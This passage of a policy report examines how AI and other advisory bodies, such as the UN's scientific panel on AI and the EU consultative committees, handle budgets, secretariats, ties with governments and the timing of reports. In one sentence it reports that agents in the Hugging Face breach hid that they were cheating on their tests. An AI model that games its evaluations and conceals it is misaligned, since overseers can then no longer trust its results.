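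| Secure computing and access to journals | Lump sum | €60,000 |
| Host organisation's charge | 10 per cent of the above | €175,000 |
| Total | | €1,925,000 |

The International Panel on Social Progress (IPSP), an independent group that raises money from universities, foundations and international organisations, planned for needs rising from €1.5 million to €2.5 million a year over 2024 to 2027, according to its *Partnership and funding*. IPSP does different work, so the match is only a rough sign that the total above is plausible.

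Salaries account for 62 per cent of the money, and translation for very little. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI offers the executive summary of its *Preliminary Report* in all six official UN languages on its website, but the full text only in English and French. At the assumed price, translating a 30,000-word report into the other four languages would cost €24,000. Even at three times that price, translation would be a cheap way to reach officials who work in Arabic, Chinese, Russian or Spanish.

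The four writers have 840 days between them and the planned work takes 795, which leaves 45 for unplanned work. A brief on an incident such as the breach of Hugging Face would need 70 days, so the writers would have to take 25 from the annual report. A fifth writer would cost €165,000, including the host's charge, and would make room for three unplanned briefs a year. A third in-person meeting would cost more, at €192,500.

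The total excludes the members' time. If each of the 40 members gives 45 days a year, or about one a week, together they work 1,800 days, compared with 1,680 for the eight staff. Paying them €450 a day would cost €891,000 with the host's charge and raise the total to €2,816,000. If they are unpaid, their employers in effect donate much of their time, which matters especially if the panel admits company employees, as the UN's does. A technology firm can easily release an employee for a day a week, but a freelance researcher or a lecturer at a badly funded university may have to refuse the appointment.

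The number of donors also affects a panel's independence. If four donors shared the €1,925,000 equally, each would give about €481,000, and losing one would force the panel to cut nearly three of its eight posts. With ten equal donors, losing one would force it to cut slightly more than one. Secretariat staff who could lose three colleagues have a strong reason to steer panel members away from a subject that might annoy a donor, even if the donor never asks them to.

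### Hosted and independent secretariats

Few advisory bodies employ all their own staff. The IPCC's small secretariat is based at the World Meteorological Organization in Geneva. Governments contribute voluntarily to a trust fund that pays for the IPCC's meetings and for the travel of experts from developing countries. The European Data Protection Board, which consists mainly of the EU's national data protection authorities, gets its staff from the European Data Protection Supervisor, the authority that oversees the EU institutions' own use of personal data.

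| Body | Secretariat in place since | Who supplies it | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Economic and Social Committee | 1958 | The committee itself | EU budget |
| European Committee of the Regions | 1994 | The committee itself | EU budget |
| IPCC | 1988 | World Meteorological Organization, as host | Mostly voluntary contributions from governments, through a trust fund |
| European Data Protection Board | 2018 | European Data Protection Supervisor | EU budget |
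| International AI Safety Report | 2023 | UK government | UK government |
| EU Scientific Panel | 2026 | AI Office and Joint Research Centre | European Commission |
| UN AI panel | 2026 | UN technology office, with ITU and UNESCO staff | Existing UN resources and voluntary contributions |

The main argument for a host is cost. Even the two EU committees, with 1,299 staff between them, share translation, computing, security and building management because each is small by EU standards. A panel with eight staff that ran its own payroll, security and legal advice might need three more posts, which would cost €450,000, while a host charges €175,000. Without a host, the panel would also be further from the officials whose plans it needs to know.

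The main argument against relying on a host is that the host has its own interests. A government that hosts a panel can stop paying for it. Before the Paris AI summit of February 2025, the UK government promised to supply the International AI Safety Report's secretariat only until there was agreement on a suitable long-term international home. A host that also receives the panel's advice, as the AI Office does, has a reason to prefer convenient questions.

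The Data Protection Board's arrangement reduces the second danger without the expense of a separate organisation. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires the Board's secretariat to follow only the instructions of the Board's chair, and gives its staff separate reporting lines from the Supervisor's other employees. The Supervisor is itself a member of the Board, so the rule keeps one member from steering the rest through the staff. The AI panel's regulation has no such rule, but the Commission could add one at almost no cost by putting the staff who serve the panel under its chair and keeping them off the AI Office's investigations. The same rule at the UN would create most of the barrier that Tucker and colleagues propose, since the technology office would still pay and house the panel's staff but could not tell them what to put in front of the panel.

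### What more money can buy

Money alone does not make an advisory body influential. The two EU committees have large budgets, but legislators receive some of their opinions late and never read others. More money can improve a panel's knowledge, but in Aghion and Tirole's model, better knowledge adds little influence on a question that officials can probably answer themselves.

However, the committees are only weak evidence that staff do not matter. They spend much of their money on representing people and regions, which an expert panel need not do, and they might have had less influence with fewer staff. Panke and colleagues found that committees influence legislators when they are quick and expert, and both require staff with time to read, draft and check. Money therefore probably matters most to bodies with the smallest budgets. A panel with two writers instead of four would have 420 days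 for 795 days of work, and would have to drop the briefs and much of the report.

Extra money can reduce a body's influence if it gives the funder control over its work. Suppose a technology company offered to double the eight-person panel's budget in return for choosing two of its three briefs. The panel could publish more and respond faster, but a ministry that disliked a finding would have an easy reason to dismiss it, and ministries that had trusted the panel would have to start checking its work themselves.

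## Building working relations with the deciding body

Officials may know little about the work of the body that advises them, even if it has able staff, secure funding and a strong mandate. They learn about it through regular contact, which varies mainly in how much each side sees of the other's unfinished work.

| Form of contact | What the advisory body learns | Example from the EU's two consultative committees |
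|---|---|---|
| Sending reports | Nothing, unless somebody replies | Opinions submitted to the Parliament and the Council |
| Regular briefings | What officials find unclear or irrelevant | A yearly debate with the Commission's president or a vice-president |
| Named contacts | Which drafts are coming, and when | Coordinators in each Commission department |
| Seats in each other's meetings | How officials argue before they settle a text | Commission officials at the committees' drafting meetings |
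| Joint work programme | Which questions officials want answered | A research plan with 11 actions |
| Written cooperation agreement | What it can remind officials they promised | Agreements signed in 2022 and 2024 |

Closer working relations take more of both sides' time. A UN panel with a staff of eight could not keep a named contact in every government. Two hours of calls and letters a month with each of the 193 member states would add up to 4,632 hours a year, nearly three people's work. Contacts with groups of states would be more manageable, since many governments already speak through groups at the UN.

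### Opinions that legislators did not know about

Sending reports works badly on its own. Hönnige and Panke (2016) studied how much EU legislators knew about the proposals of the EU's two advisory committees on two laws, one creating the European citizens' initiative and the other opening postal services to competition. Legislators did not always read the committees' opinions and generally knew little about their proposals. They knew more when a committee had promoted its position from early on by holding seminars, taking part in hearings and circulating extra material.

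The sender-receiver model, in which committees trade information for influence, assumes that legislators know the information exists. Suppose 100 legislators work on a draft law, 20 of them know what a committee has proposed, and a quarter of those 20 would use the proposal. The committee influences five legislators. If it made its opinion twice as persuasive, it would influence ten. If it kept the same opinion but made sure 60 legislators knew of it, it would influence fifteen.

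Two laws are a small sample, and awareness is only the second step on the scale from delivered advice to a changed outcome. Committees may also promote an opinion harder when legislators are already interested in the subject, so some of the awareness attributed to seminars and hearings may come from that existing interest. Still, the finding is plausible, and promotion takes few resources to try.

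The committees have been slow to act on it. The European Court of Auditors examined the Committee of the Regions' publicity for 30 of its texts from 2019 to 2024. The committee had used several channels for 20, only social media for five, and had no record of any publicity for the other five, three of which were short political resolutions. The Economic and Social Committee's system could not record such work. Both committees doubled their social media following over the period, to about 220,000 each, but few of those followers will have been legislators working on the law in question.

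The UN panel is probably better known to its audience than the committees are to theirs, because its leaders are a Nobel laureate and one of the most cited computer scientists. But a minister who knows of the panel may not know what its report found.

### Putting the relationship in writing

Since that study, both committees have signed new agreements with the Commission and the Parliament. The 2022 *Protocol on cooperation* between the European Commission and the European Economic and Social Committee covers the start of the process as well as the end. Once the Commission has adopted its annual work programme, the two sides choose five subjects for exploratory opinions, which the Commission requests before it has drafted a law. The committee must deliver each opinion in time for the planned proposal, and in principle the Commission will refer to it when assessing the proposal's likely effects.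 The Commission also promises to give reasons "for following up or not" on the committee's suggestions, including those in opinions that nobody requested. Each Commission department has coordinators who meet the committee's secretariat at least once a year.

The Committee of the Regions renewed its own agreement with the Commission in March 2024. Under the European Commission and European Committee of the Regions' *Protocol on cooperation*, the Commission sends the committee "targeted replies" giving its position on the main proposals in each opinion and its reasons for rejecting any. The Commission "shall strive" to reply within three months, though the auditors describe this as a requirement. Officials in charge of a draft law attend the committee's meetings "as far as possible". Such wording makes the agreements easy to sign but hard to enforce. The duty to act or explain in EU financial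 law is firmer because legislators wrote it into a regulation.

According to the auditors, the Commission replies to the Economic and Social Committee in a follow-up document every quarter. In one such document, the European Commission (2024) covered the opinions from the committee's April 2024 session, including an own-initiative opinion on contact between young people in the EU and Britain. It also answered an opinion left over from January, at least three months after the committee adopted it. A committee can still learn from a late reply which of its arguments failed, and use that the next time the subject comes up.

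The agreements with the Parliament, which both committees signed on 14 May 2024, give them more access to meetings. According to the EESC's *Cooperation agreement* page, its rapporteurs may attend the debriefings that parliamentary committees hold on trilogues, the closed negotiations in which the Parliament, the Council and the Commission settle the final text of a law. Rapporteurs who attend learn which points remain open, though they do not take part in the negotiations. The EESC's president also takes part in the meetings of the Parliament's committee chairs. The Parliament can ask the EESC for exploratory opinions and for evaluations of existing laws to find gaps in how governments apply them, according to the EESC's press release (2024). The European Committee of the Regions reports that its agreement provides for the two sides' rapporteurs to invite each other to meetings.

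Neither committee has such an agreement with the Council, the other half of the EU's legislature. According to the European Committee of the Regions' *Cooperation with EU Institutions and Agreements* page, the committee instead works with whichever government holds the Council's presidency, and the Council may invite its representatives to working parties on subjects that affect regions. The presidency passes to another country every six months, so the committee has to build relations with new officials each time. National governments are also the legislators most likely to have their own specialists, so they need a committee's knowledge least.

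It is not yet clear whether the agreements have changed any legislation, because they are too recent and nobody has compared laws made before and after them closely enough. They do suggest that it is sensible to try out practices before formalising them. The Economic and Social Committee had tried several of the practices with the Parliament for some years before the two wrote them down, so both knew what they were agreeing to. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU to strengthen regional dimension of research and innovation* reports that the Commission and the Committee of the Regions likewise ran a joint plan on research policy from 2020 to 2025 before signing a second in April 2026, whose 11 actions are due by the end of the Commission's current term.

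Over decades, good relations may also lead to new legal rights. Schönlau (2017), in *Beyond mere 'consultation'*, traces how the Committee of the Regions grew after its first meeting in 1994. The treaties at first required the EU institutions to consult it in five policy areas. A revision in the 1990s raised this to ten, and the Lisbon Treaty added more, along with the right to defend the committee's prerogatives in court. The committee had lobbied the Commission and national governments for such changes, and six of its members sat as observers in the convention that drafted the EU's failed constitution, the source of some of the Lisbon provisions. Schönlau worked for one of the committee's political groups, so he had reason to value its efforts, but he also credits other causes, such as wider worries about the EU's legitimacy. He notes that the Commission mainly wanted to know how EU policies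 worked locally, while some in the Parliament wanted added democratic legitimacy. The committee could present the same position to each in different terms.

### What governments asked the UN panel

The UN panel's main regular contact with governments is its exchange with the General Assembly, which first took place on 19 June 2026. According to UN Transcripts, four groups of states, 30 individual countries and the Holy See spoke, but the United States did not.

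Governments disagreed about what they wanted from the panel. Uruguay, speaking for the G77 and China, asked whether the report would contain concrete recommendations, particularly for developing countries, and China wanted them to be practical and actionable. India told the panel to avoid "policy prescription", and Switzerland said that drafting political recommendations was not the panel's role. The EU and Britain asked how the panel would tell governments that its findings warranted action without exceeding its mandate.

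Bengio answered that the panel makes no recommendations because it would otherwise be "very quickly politicized", and that the Global Dialogue was the place for governments to weigh the evidence against their own values. But he did advise them on how to decide. Studies of AI's effects take months or years, he said, so governments will often have to act without all the evidence, and they should then consider how much is at stake. A panel with a non-prescriptive mandate can give this kind of advice without telling governments which policy to choose.

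The exchange also gave governments a way to influence the panel's agenda. The EU's delegate proposed nine subjects for thematic briefs, from education and labour markets to malicious use by non-state actors. Ressa listed the subjects the panel had already discussed, including the environment, child safety and how well existing governance instruments work. The environment and children were on both lists, but the panel had discussed them before the EU's proposal, so the overlap doesn't show that the EU changed the panel's plans. The first brief covered the breach of Hugging Face, which was on neither list.

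The meeting had limits as a conversation. Delegates had three minutes each, or five if they spoke for a group, and the co-chairs had less than half an hour in total to answer 35 speakers. Estonia asked how the panel would work with governments after the Dialogue, and Britain asked whether it would publish its methods and how much people outside the panel had helped with the drafting. The co-chairs answered none of these questions directly. The panel had not yet published its report, so they often told delegates to wait for it.

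A second exchange some weeks after publication would let governments ask about findings they had read. Several delegations were ready to send questions in writing, and the panel could publish its answers. A record of what each government wanted to know would also help the panel choose the subjects of later briefs.

### People and tests that link several bodies

A person who sits on two bodies can carry knowledge between them even if the bodies have no agreement to share it. Bengio co-chairs the UN panel, sits on the EU's Scientific Panel and chairs the International AI Safety Report. When Britain asked how the UN panel would avoid repeating that report's work, Ressa replied that the panel had relied on and cited the report's synthesis of AI's capabilities and risks.

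This saves time, but if all three bodies warned of the same danger, a minister might take the warnings as three separate judgements, when one scientist had a leading part in two of them and one report had drawn on another. The bodies can prevent this by stating which findings they checked for themselves. A shared member also has to keep each body's confidential information separate. Someone who has seen a company's documents as a rapporteur for the EU panel cannot use them in a UN draft, even if they contradict the draft.

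The EU panel's natural contact in the AI Office is the Lead Scientific Adviser, a post the Commission included in its 2024 plans for the Office to keep its model evaluations scientifically sound. Such an adviser can follow a technical argument and explain it to the lawyers who draft decisions. The adviser also makes the Office better informed, so the Office depends on the panel for fewer questions. The panel probably gains more than it loses, since advice that nobody in the Office understands would have no effect.

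National AI institutes, the government bodies that evaluate advanced models, have gone further and work together on tests. In November 2024 they launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco. Its founding members came from Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United States and the European Commission. China was not a founding member. Since December 2025 the network has been called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

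In a joint test, several institutes evaluate the same model and compare their methods and results. One such test in 2025 covered AI agents. If two institutes get different results, they have to find out whether the cause is the model, the language of the test or one institute's setup. Officials who have done this work together are likely to trust a shared result more than one they only read in a report. The institutes also belong to governments, so their findings reach ministers more directly than those of an outside panel.

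The UN panel has no such arrangement with the institutes, but it has an opportunity to make one. When the panel published its brief on the Hugging Face breach, Guterres encouraged experts from leading AI companies and safety institutes to engage further with the panel's work, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. The institutes could check the technical claims in a draft, and the panel could take the results to the many countries that have no institute.

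### Going through parliaments, the press and companies

When officials do not respond, an advisory body can turn to people who can put pressure on them. Members of parliament can question a minister and vote on a ministry's budget. Journalists can embarrass officials by reporting that they ignored a warning. Companies can change their own conduct without waiting for a rule, or tell a government that they would accept one.

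The UN panel has used the press from the start. Guterres introduced its *Preliminary Report* to journalists before the Geneva meeting, with both co-chairs joining by video, according to a UN transcript. Its September brief gave reporters striking details: about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and some had tried to hide that they were cheating on their tests. On the day the brief came out, Guterres publicly supported it, and Finland, Norway and 20 other countries launched their call for control of advanced models. The countries had very likely agreed on the text before then, so the brief can hardly have caused the call, but it gave them a new example to cite.

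The 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI also had difficulty keeping to one message in public. In its press release, the panel said that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", but made clear that the brief did not predict a severe loss of control. At a press event that day, Joelle Barral, a panel member and Google DeepMind executive, said that "investing in fear is not that helpful", according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks*. She was answering a question about a former Anthropic employee's prediction that AI could kill everyone by 2030. At the same event, Bengio called for a rational discussion of both the uncertainty and the severity of the risks.

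Two days later Bengio told the Security Council that AI companies admitted their products posed catastrophic risks "yet offer no convincing technical solutions" (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*). *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he also called for governments to license the most advanced AI. He is free to hold that view, and the panel's members serve as individuals. But in June he had told governments that the panel made no recommendations, and a delegate who hears its co-chair ask for licences may not distinguish his view from the panel's. A government that opposes licensing could cite the speech as evidence that the panel has taken sides, and could quote Barral in support of its own position. Neither remark was a finding of the panel. The co-chairs could reduce the confusion by saying, each time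 they speak, whether they speak for the panel.

Executives from three leading AI companies briefed the Council at the same meeting, according to Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). These companies can speak to governments without going through the panel, and they know things about their models that the panel does not. Morocco's delegate had told the Assembly in June that governments had so far learned about AI from the companies that make it. The panel can therefore be useful even without secret information, by telling governments which of the companies' claims the published evidence supports.

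The EU's Scientific Panel is less free to go public because of its confidentiality rules. It can still publish most of its opinions, and the European Parliament could invite its chair to a hearing on them. Any advisory body that goes public should warn the officials concerned first. An official who learns of a criticism from a journalist may well stop sharing drafts, and the advisory body would then lose a long-term source of information in return for brief press coverage.

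### When closeness costs independence

Close contact can change what an advisory body works on before it changes any conclusion. In its agreement with the Commission, the Committee of the Regions agrees to consider the Commission's priorities and deadlines when setting its own. The two sides also agree in advance on the focus and time frame of each requested opinion. These arrangements make the opinions more useful to the Commission, but they leave less time for subjects the Commission would prefer to avoid. For the panel budgeted in the previous section, five requested briefs a year would take more than two-fifths of the writers' time.

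Access can also become a favour that officials can withdraw. Members who rely on seeing drafts early may soften their criticism to keep that access, even if no one asks them to. The Commission's agreement with the Committee of the Regions allows the two to lend each other staff. People on loan learn how the other institution works, but they will eventually return to their own and may not want to have made enemies there.

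The UN panel relies largely on rules about access. Ressa told the Assembly that the panel distinguishes interest, which she called healthy, from interference. Besides members' continuing disclosure of their interests, she listed three safeguards: members accept confidentiality arrangements, the people who support the panel have limited roles, and the panel strictly limits who can attend its meetings or see its documents. These measures protect the drafts well but do little about a member who holds back for fear of losing access, since nobody outside the panel would know what the member left unsaid.

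Two practices can help an advisory body stay independent while it works closely with officials. It can reserve a fixed part of its time, perhaps half, for work it chooses itself, and tell the deciding body so before accepting any requests. It can also publish a list of its meetings with officials and companies, and the comments it received on drafts. Officials should be free to correct facts in a draft, and publishing their comments lets readers judge whether the advisory body also changed its conclusions to please them.

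## Delivering advice while the decision is still open

Officials who work closely with an advisory body can tell it when they expect to settle a text, but the body still has to finish its advice before then. The European Court of Auditors cites the OECD's view that advice can influence a parliamentary debate if it is published just before, but has much less effect if it arrives a day later.

### Four stages of a closing window

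The 2026 audit of the EU's two consultative committees shows how the time to influence a draft law runs out as it moves through the European Parliament. One of the Parliament's own committees takes charge of the draft and appoints a rapporteur, here the member who steers the law through. The committee holds a first debate, its members submit and discuss amendments, and it votes. The whole Parliament then votes in plenary. The audit sorts the consultative committees' opinions into four "landing zones", according to how far the Parliament has got when each opinion arrives.

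| Landing zone | Stage in the Parliament | What an adviser can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | Rapporteur's appointment and first debate | Give the rapporteur ideas before positions form |
| Acceptable | Members submit and discuss amendments | Persuade a member to propose an amendment |
| Delayed | The committee has voted | Persuade a political group to reopen the point in plenary |
| Late | The plenary has voted | Very little, except during negotiations with the Council |

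The institutions also set formal deadlines. Since 2009 the Parliament has allowed three months for an opinion except in some urgent cases, and it allows the same period for 77 per cent of its requests to the Committee of the Regions. The Council sometimes sets a date but usually asks for the opinion as soon as possible. The figures below cover mandatory referrals from 2019 to 2024, which are draft laws on which the treaties require the institutions to consult a committee.

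| Mandatory referrals, 2019–2024 | European Economic and Social Committee | European Committee of the Regions |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion met the institution's deadline | 239 of 336 (71%) | 14 of 43 (33%) |
| Opinion arrived before the parliamentary committee voted | 237 of 281 (84%) | 32 of 43 (74%) |

The 281 leaves out 55 referrals that followed special procedures or had not yet reached a vote.

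Both committees told the auditors that they give priority to the vote over the formal deadline. The Committee of the Regions missed the formal deadline 29 times, but at least 18 of those opinions still arrived before the vote, so its 33 per cent makes it look worse than it was. The higher figures are slightly too favourable, though, because they count opinions that arrived when members were already discussing amendments. Of the sampled opinions the auditors could assess, six of the Economic and Social Committee's twelve and three of the Committee of the Regions' four missed the optimal zone. These samples are small, and the dates show only that an opinion could have been useful, not that legislators read it.

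### Where the days went

Between 2019 and 2024, the average time the Economic and Social Committee took to adopt an opinion on a referral rose from 97 to 120 days, while at the Committee of the Regions it fell from 248 to 207 days.

| Average days | Economic and Social Committee, 2019 | 2024 | Committee of the Regions, 2019 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From assignment to a vote in the specialist section or commission | 80 | 101 | 165 | 118 |
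| From that vote to adoption by the full committee | 17 | 19 | 83 | 89 |
| Total | 97 | 120 | 248 | 207 |

Almost all of the Economic and Social Committee's extra time came before the section's vote. The auditors point out that its three groups need time to reach a consensus and that its rules do not limit the number of meetings. But in three of the 14 mandatory referrals in the sample, the study group first met more than three months after the committee had assigned the opinion, when the usual deadline had already passed. In one of the three, it first met after more than six months.

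The Committee of the Regions did not improve steadily. Its average fell to 142 days in 2020 but was back at 225 by 2023. It handles few referrals, six in 2019 and twelve in 2024, so one slow opinion can shift the average noticeably.

Much of the delay comes from waiting for the plenary, the meeting of all members that adopts the opinion. The Economic and Social Committee holds nine plenaries a year, or one about every 41 days, so a text finished on a random date would wait about 20 days on average. The actual average was between 17 and 20 days in every year except 2020. The Committee of the Regions meets five or six times a year, which implies an average wait of about 33 days, but its actual average was between 37 and 89. The calendar explains only part of the wait at the Committee of the Regions. Deadlines for translation and amendments before each plenary may explain some of the rest.

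Neither committee has a system that automatically warns staff when a deadline is near. The Economic and Social Committee began tracking its internal deadlines in a spreadsheet at the end of 2024. That committee uses 40 performance indicators and the Committee of the Regions uses 87, but none measures whether opinions arrive on time. The auditors want both committees to correct this by December 2027.

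### Counting back from the decision date

An advisory body can avoid many of these delays by scheduling each step backward from the date of the decision. The example here uses the panel of 40 scientists and four writers budgeted above. Its deadline is 3 May 2027, when the second Global Dialogue on AI Governance opens. The four writers need 21 weeks to draft an ordinary 30,000-word report, which takes 420 days of work, and about four weeks to draft an urgent 5,000-word brief, which takes 70. The other durations are assumptions.

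| Step, counting back from 3 May 2027 | Ordinary report | Must start by | Urgent brief | Must start by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governments read it and consult their ministries | 8 weeks | 8 March 2027 | 2 weeks | 19 April 2027 |
| Translation and layout | 4 weeks | 8 February 2027 | 1 week | 12 April 2027 |
| Adoption by the members | 3 weeks | 18 January 2027 | 1 week | 5 April 2027 |
| Outside review and revision | 8 weeks | 23 November 2026 | 1 week | 29 March 2027 |
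| Drafting | 21 weeks | 29 June 2026 | 4 weeks | 1 March 2027 |
| Total | 44 weeks | | 9 weeks | |

On this schedule, the writers would have had to start the 2027 report two days before the UN panel published its 2026 report. For each brief the same four people write in the meantime, they would have had to start another three and a half weeks earlier.

The best time to cut from a report's schedule is time spent waiting, when nobody is working on the text. A panel that adopts its reports in writing by a fixed date does not have to wait for a meeting. The UN panel used something similar in 2026. At the end of the drafting, each member could read the whole text and either sign off or have a disagreement stated at the end of the report, so no single member could block it. According to UN Transcripts, Bengio told the General Assembly that no member had needed to have a disagreement stated. But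 with a short sign-off, busy members may approve pages they have only skimmed.

Every other cut has a price:

- **Review.** Reviewers can read each chapter as soon as it is ready, which saves several weeks, but they may then miss contradictions between chapters. If the panel skips review altogether, readers find the mistakes after publication, when an opponent can use one wrong figure to discredit the rest.
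- **Translation.** The panel can publish in English first and add the other languages later. Officials who work in English then get a head start of up to four weeks, which is awkward for a UN panel that is supposed to give every government the same assessment at the same time.
- **Drafting.** The surest way to draft faster is to cover fewer subjects. Governments may then find nothing on the question they have to decide.
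- **Reading time.** This is tempting to cut because the panel does not feel the loss. The governments that need most time are those without AI specialists, and in Aghion and Tirole's model these are the ones most likely to rely on the advice.

A longer schedule also makes the evidence older. If the writers stopped collecting figures when they finished drafting on 23 November, the figures would be more than five months old when the Dialogue opened. Ressa told journalists in July that the top score on Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test for AI systems, had risen from 8 to 45 per cent in 16 months. At that pace, the reported top score would be about 12 percentage points too low after five months. A panel can reduce the problem by putting the fastest-moving figures in a short annex and updating it just before adoption.

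### Two working days before Geneva

The UN panel had far less time in 2026. Its members were appointed in February and first met on 3 March, 120 days before their report came out. The Economic and Social Committee also took an average of 120 days over a single opinion in 2024. According to a UN transcript, Ressa said that the members wrote the report "in about a month and a half" and that it included figures up to May.

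The panel saved time mainly by cutting scope. The members called their first report preliminary, and Bengio told the Assembly they had known from the start that it could not be comprehensive. A fuller report is due in 2027, according to The Standard. The panel also went without formal outside review and a full set of translations.

Finally, the panel gave governments a few days to read the report before the Dialogue. In April, UN News (2026) still expected the panel to release it at the Dialogue, but the panel published it five days earlier, on the morning of Wednesday 1 July in New York. The Dialogue opened in Geneva on Monday 6 July, so most governments had Thursday and Friday to read it, plus a weekend when many delegates would have been travelling.

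An ambassador could have read the executive summary in that time and added a finding or two to a speech, but a ministry could hardly have sent the report to its colleagues in health, labour and justice, collected their comments and agreed a national position. Some governments had anticipated this problem. On 19 June South Korea asked the panel to share the report with member states before the Dialogue, and Pakistan said that early clarity about its scope would help governments take part "more substantively".

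The order of events in Geneva helped somewhat. The organisers' draft timetable had placed an hour of government statements before the panel's presentation, but the later United Nations programme put the panel first, from 9:30 to 10:30, immediately before a two-hour session for ministers. The ministers could therefore hear the findings before they spoke, although most had probably brought prepared statements.

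The short notice did less damage than it would have done before a vote, because the Dialogue takes no decisions. Its co-chairs wrote their summary afterwards, so they had more than five days to use the report, and governments have the ten months between the two Dialogues to study it. Five days was just enough for governments that already had AI experts to use the report in the first Dialogue's discussions, but too short for most others.

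Late delivery could do more harm in 2027, because governments are supposed to agree on "common understandings" and will have to negotiate them before the Dialogue opens. If the panel publishes its annual report in late April, governments will probably have nearly finished the text. Even 8 March could be too late to influence the main points. The panel could first issue a short brief on the evidence on subjects the common understandings are likely to cover. If the writers followed the same steps as for the urgent brief in the table, they would have to start by 14 December 2026 to publish it by 1 February.

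Tucker and colleagues object that the panel's reports follow a political calendar it does not control, which they see as part of the unsettled question of its independence from governments. A fixed date lets governments decide how long the scientists have, and a government that wanted a thin report could press for an early meeting. But a report that ignored the calendar would be less likely to affect decisions. The panel can protect itself by deciding in advance which subjects to leave out if time runs short, and by saying in the report what it left out and why.

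### Formats for shorter windows

Annual reports suit meetings whose dates are known a year ahead. In June the EU asked the panel what it planned for rapid assessments between annual reports. The panel published its first thematic brief, on the breach of Hugging Face, on 21 September. According to dpa-AFX, the breach took place between May and July, so the brief came out seven to twelve weeks after the breach ended. The urgent schedule above allows seven weeks from the start of drafting to publication.

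The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI saved time by releasing the brief as an "advance unedited version". It also separated what the incident had shown from what might happen with more capable agents. This helps a panel work quickly, because members can agree on the established facts without first settling their disagreements about the future.

The date gave the brief an unusually large audience of leaders who were already discussing AI. On Friday of that week, scientists, lawmakers and campaigners at a nearby conference called for inspections and emergency shutdown mechanisms, according to El Cronista's *UN*, an EFE news agency report. The report also describes Donald Trump telling the General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme" for regulating AI. Good timing helps mainly with governments that have not yet made up their minds.

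The International AI Safety Report published two short, planned "Key Updates" in October and November 2025, between its first full edition in January 2025 and its second in February 2026. The first update covered new AI capabilities and their implications for risk, and the second covered technical safeguards and risk management. An update can be short because the full edition provides the background and the writers need to review only the evidence that has changed. Readers have to work out which parts of the older text still hold, so an update should list the findings it replaces. A planned update may also miss an incident that happens a week after publication, whereas the UN panel can issue a brief whenever it thinks one necessary.

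The EU's consultative committees shorten their procedure for urgent drafts by letting a single rapporteur-general take them directly to the plenary. The Economic and Social Committee can also shorten its translation deadlines. The Committee of the Regions used fast-track procedures for 55 of its 357 opinions (15 per cent) between 2019 and 2024, nearly twice the Economic and Social Committee's share. But 40 of those 55 were resolutions, which have no legal standing at the Council. In the seven urgent cases in the auditors' sample, the Committee of the Regions had no time to involve outside experts.

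These fast-track opinions skip the drafting meetings but still need a plenary. At the Committee of the Regions, a rapporteur-general who finishes a text the day after one plenary may wait two months for the next, and the parliamentary committee may vote in the meantime. An extra online meeting or a written vote would solve this more easily than faster drafting. The EU's Scientific Panel has the same choice to make about its alerts, because the AI Office's two-week limit for deciding on an alert starts only after the panel has voted on it and sent it.

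## How long influence takes and how it is lost

Advice that comes too late for one law can still affect the next, if the advisory body still exists and governments still listen to it. The histories of four bodies give some idea of how long this takes and what it requires besides good advice.

### From data protection group to binding decisions

The EU's Data Protection Directive of 1995 set up the Article 29 Working Party, a purely advisory group of national data protection authorities named after the article that created it. Poullet and Gutwirth (2008), in *The contribution of the article 29 working party*, describe a group that met about four times a year and had no budget, office or secretariat of its own. The Commission provided the secretariat and often helped to write the documents. The group's mandate was stronger than its resources, because it could make recommendations on its own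 initiative and the Commission had to report publicly on its response, with copies to the Parliament and the Council.

In September 1999 the Working Party recommended that the EU include a right to data protection in the charter of fundamental rights it was about to draft. The Charter of December 2000 contains such a right, separate from the right to privacy, and requires an independent authority to enforce it. Poullet and Gutwirth count this as the group's first major achievement. They also credit its chairman, the Italian jurist Stefano Rodotà, who sat in the convention that drafted the Charter. Rodotà's seat in the convention may have mattered more than the recommendation. In 2001 the Commission adopted, on the group's proposal, standard contract clauses for companies that send personal data outside the EU.

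The Working Party lost when the Commission had already reached a political agreement with Washington. It objected to the Safe Harbour arrangement of 2000, which let American companies receive Europeans' data if they promised to follow certain principles, and to a later deal that gave American authorities the records of airline passengers. The Commission went ahead with both. The group also criticised the 2006 directive that made phone and internet companies store records of their customers' communications. Poullet and Gutwirth call the Commission both the group's first ally and its "first enemy". The European Parliament was another ally, and cited the group's opinions in the disputes over airline data and stored communications.

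Some of these objections succeeded in court years later. The Court of Justice annulled the airline deal in 2006, though only because the EU had used the wrong legal basis. It struck down the directive on stored communications in 2014 and Safe Harbour in 2015, and both judgments drew on the Charter's article on data protection. So a right that the Working Party had proposed in 1999 helped defeat two measures it had failed to stop. The judges also relied on the older right to privacy, and might have ruled the same way on that right alone.

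The power to bind came from a different need, which arose when the Commission proposed a new data protection law in 2012. A company active in several countries would deal mainly with one national authority, so the others needed a way to challenge that authority's decisions. Governments were slow to choose one, and in 2013 the Council presidency had not yet made any proposal on the powers of the planned European Data Protection Board (Council of the EU, 2013). Viviane Reding, the commissioner in charge, told the Working Party that making its opinions binding could often be "an excellent way" to develop the law, Out-Law reported. By early 2015, governments were discussing how courts would review the Board's "legally binding" decisions (Council of the EU, 2015). Peers (2015) called the Board a "super-powered version" of the Working Party because it could settle disputes between authorities that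 the older group could only discuss.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect on 25 May 2018, and the Board replaced the Working Party. According to the EDPB's *Legacy* page, the Board endorsed the group's guidelines on the new law at its first meeting, so companies could keep relying on them. The EDPB (2020) reports that it adopted its first binding decision on 9 November 2020, after several authorities had objected to the Irish authority's draft decision against Twitter, including the size of the fine. That decision came 24 years after the Working Party began its work.

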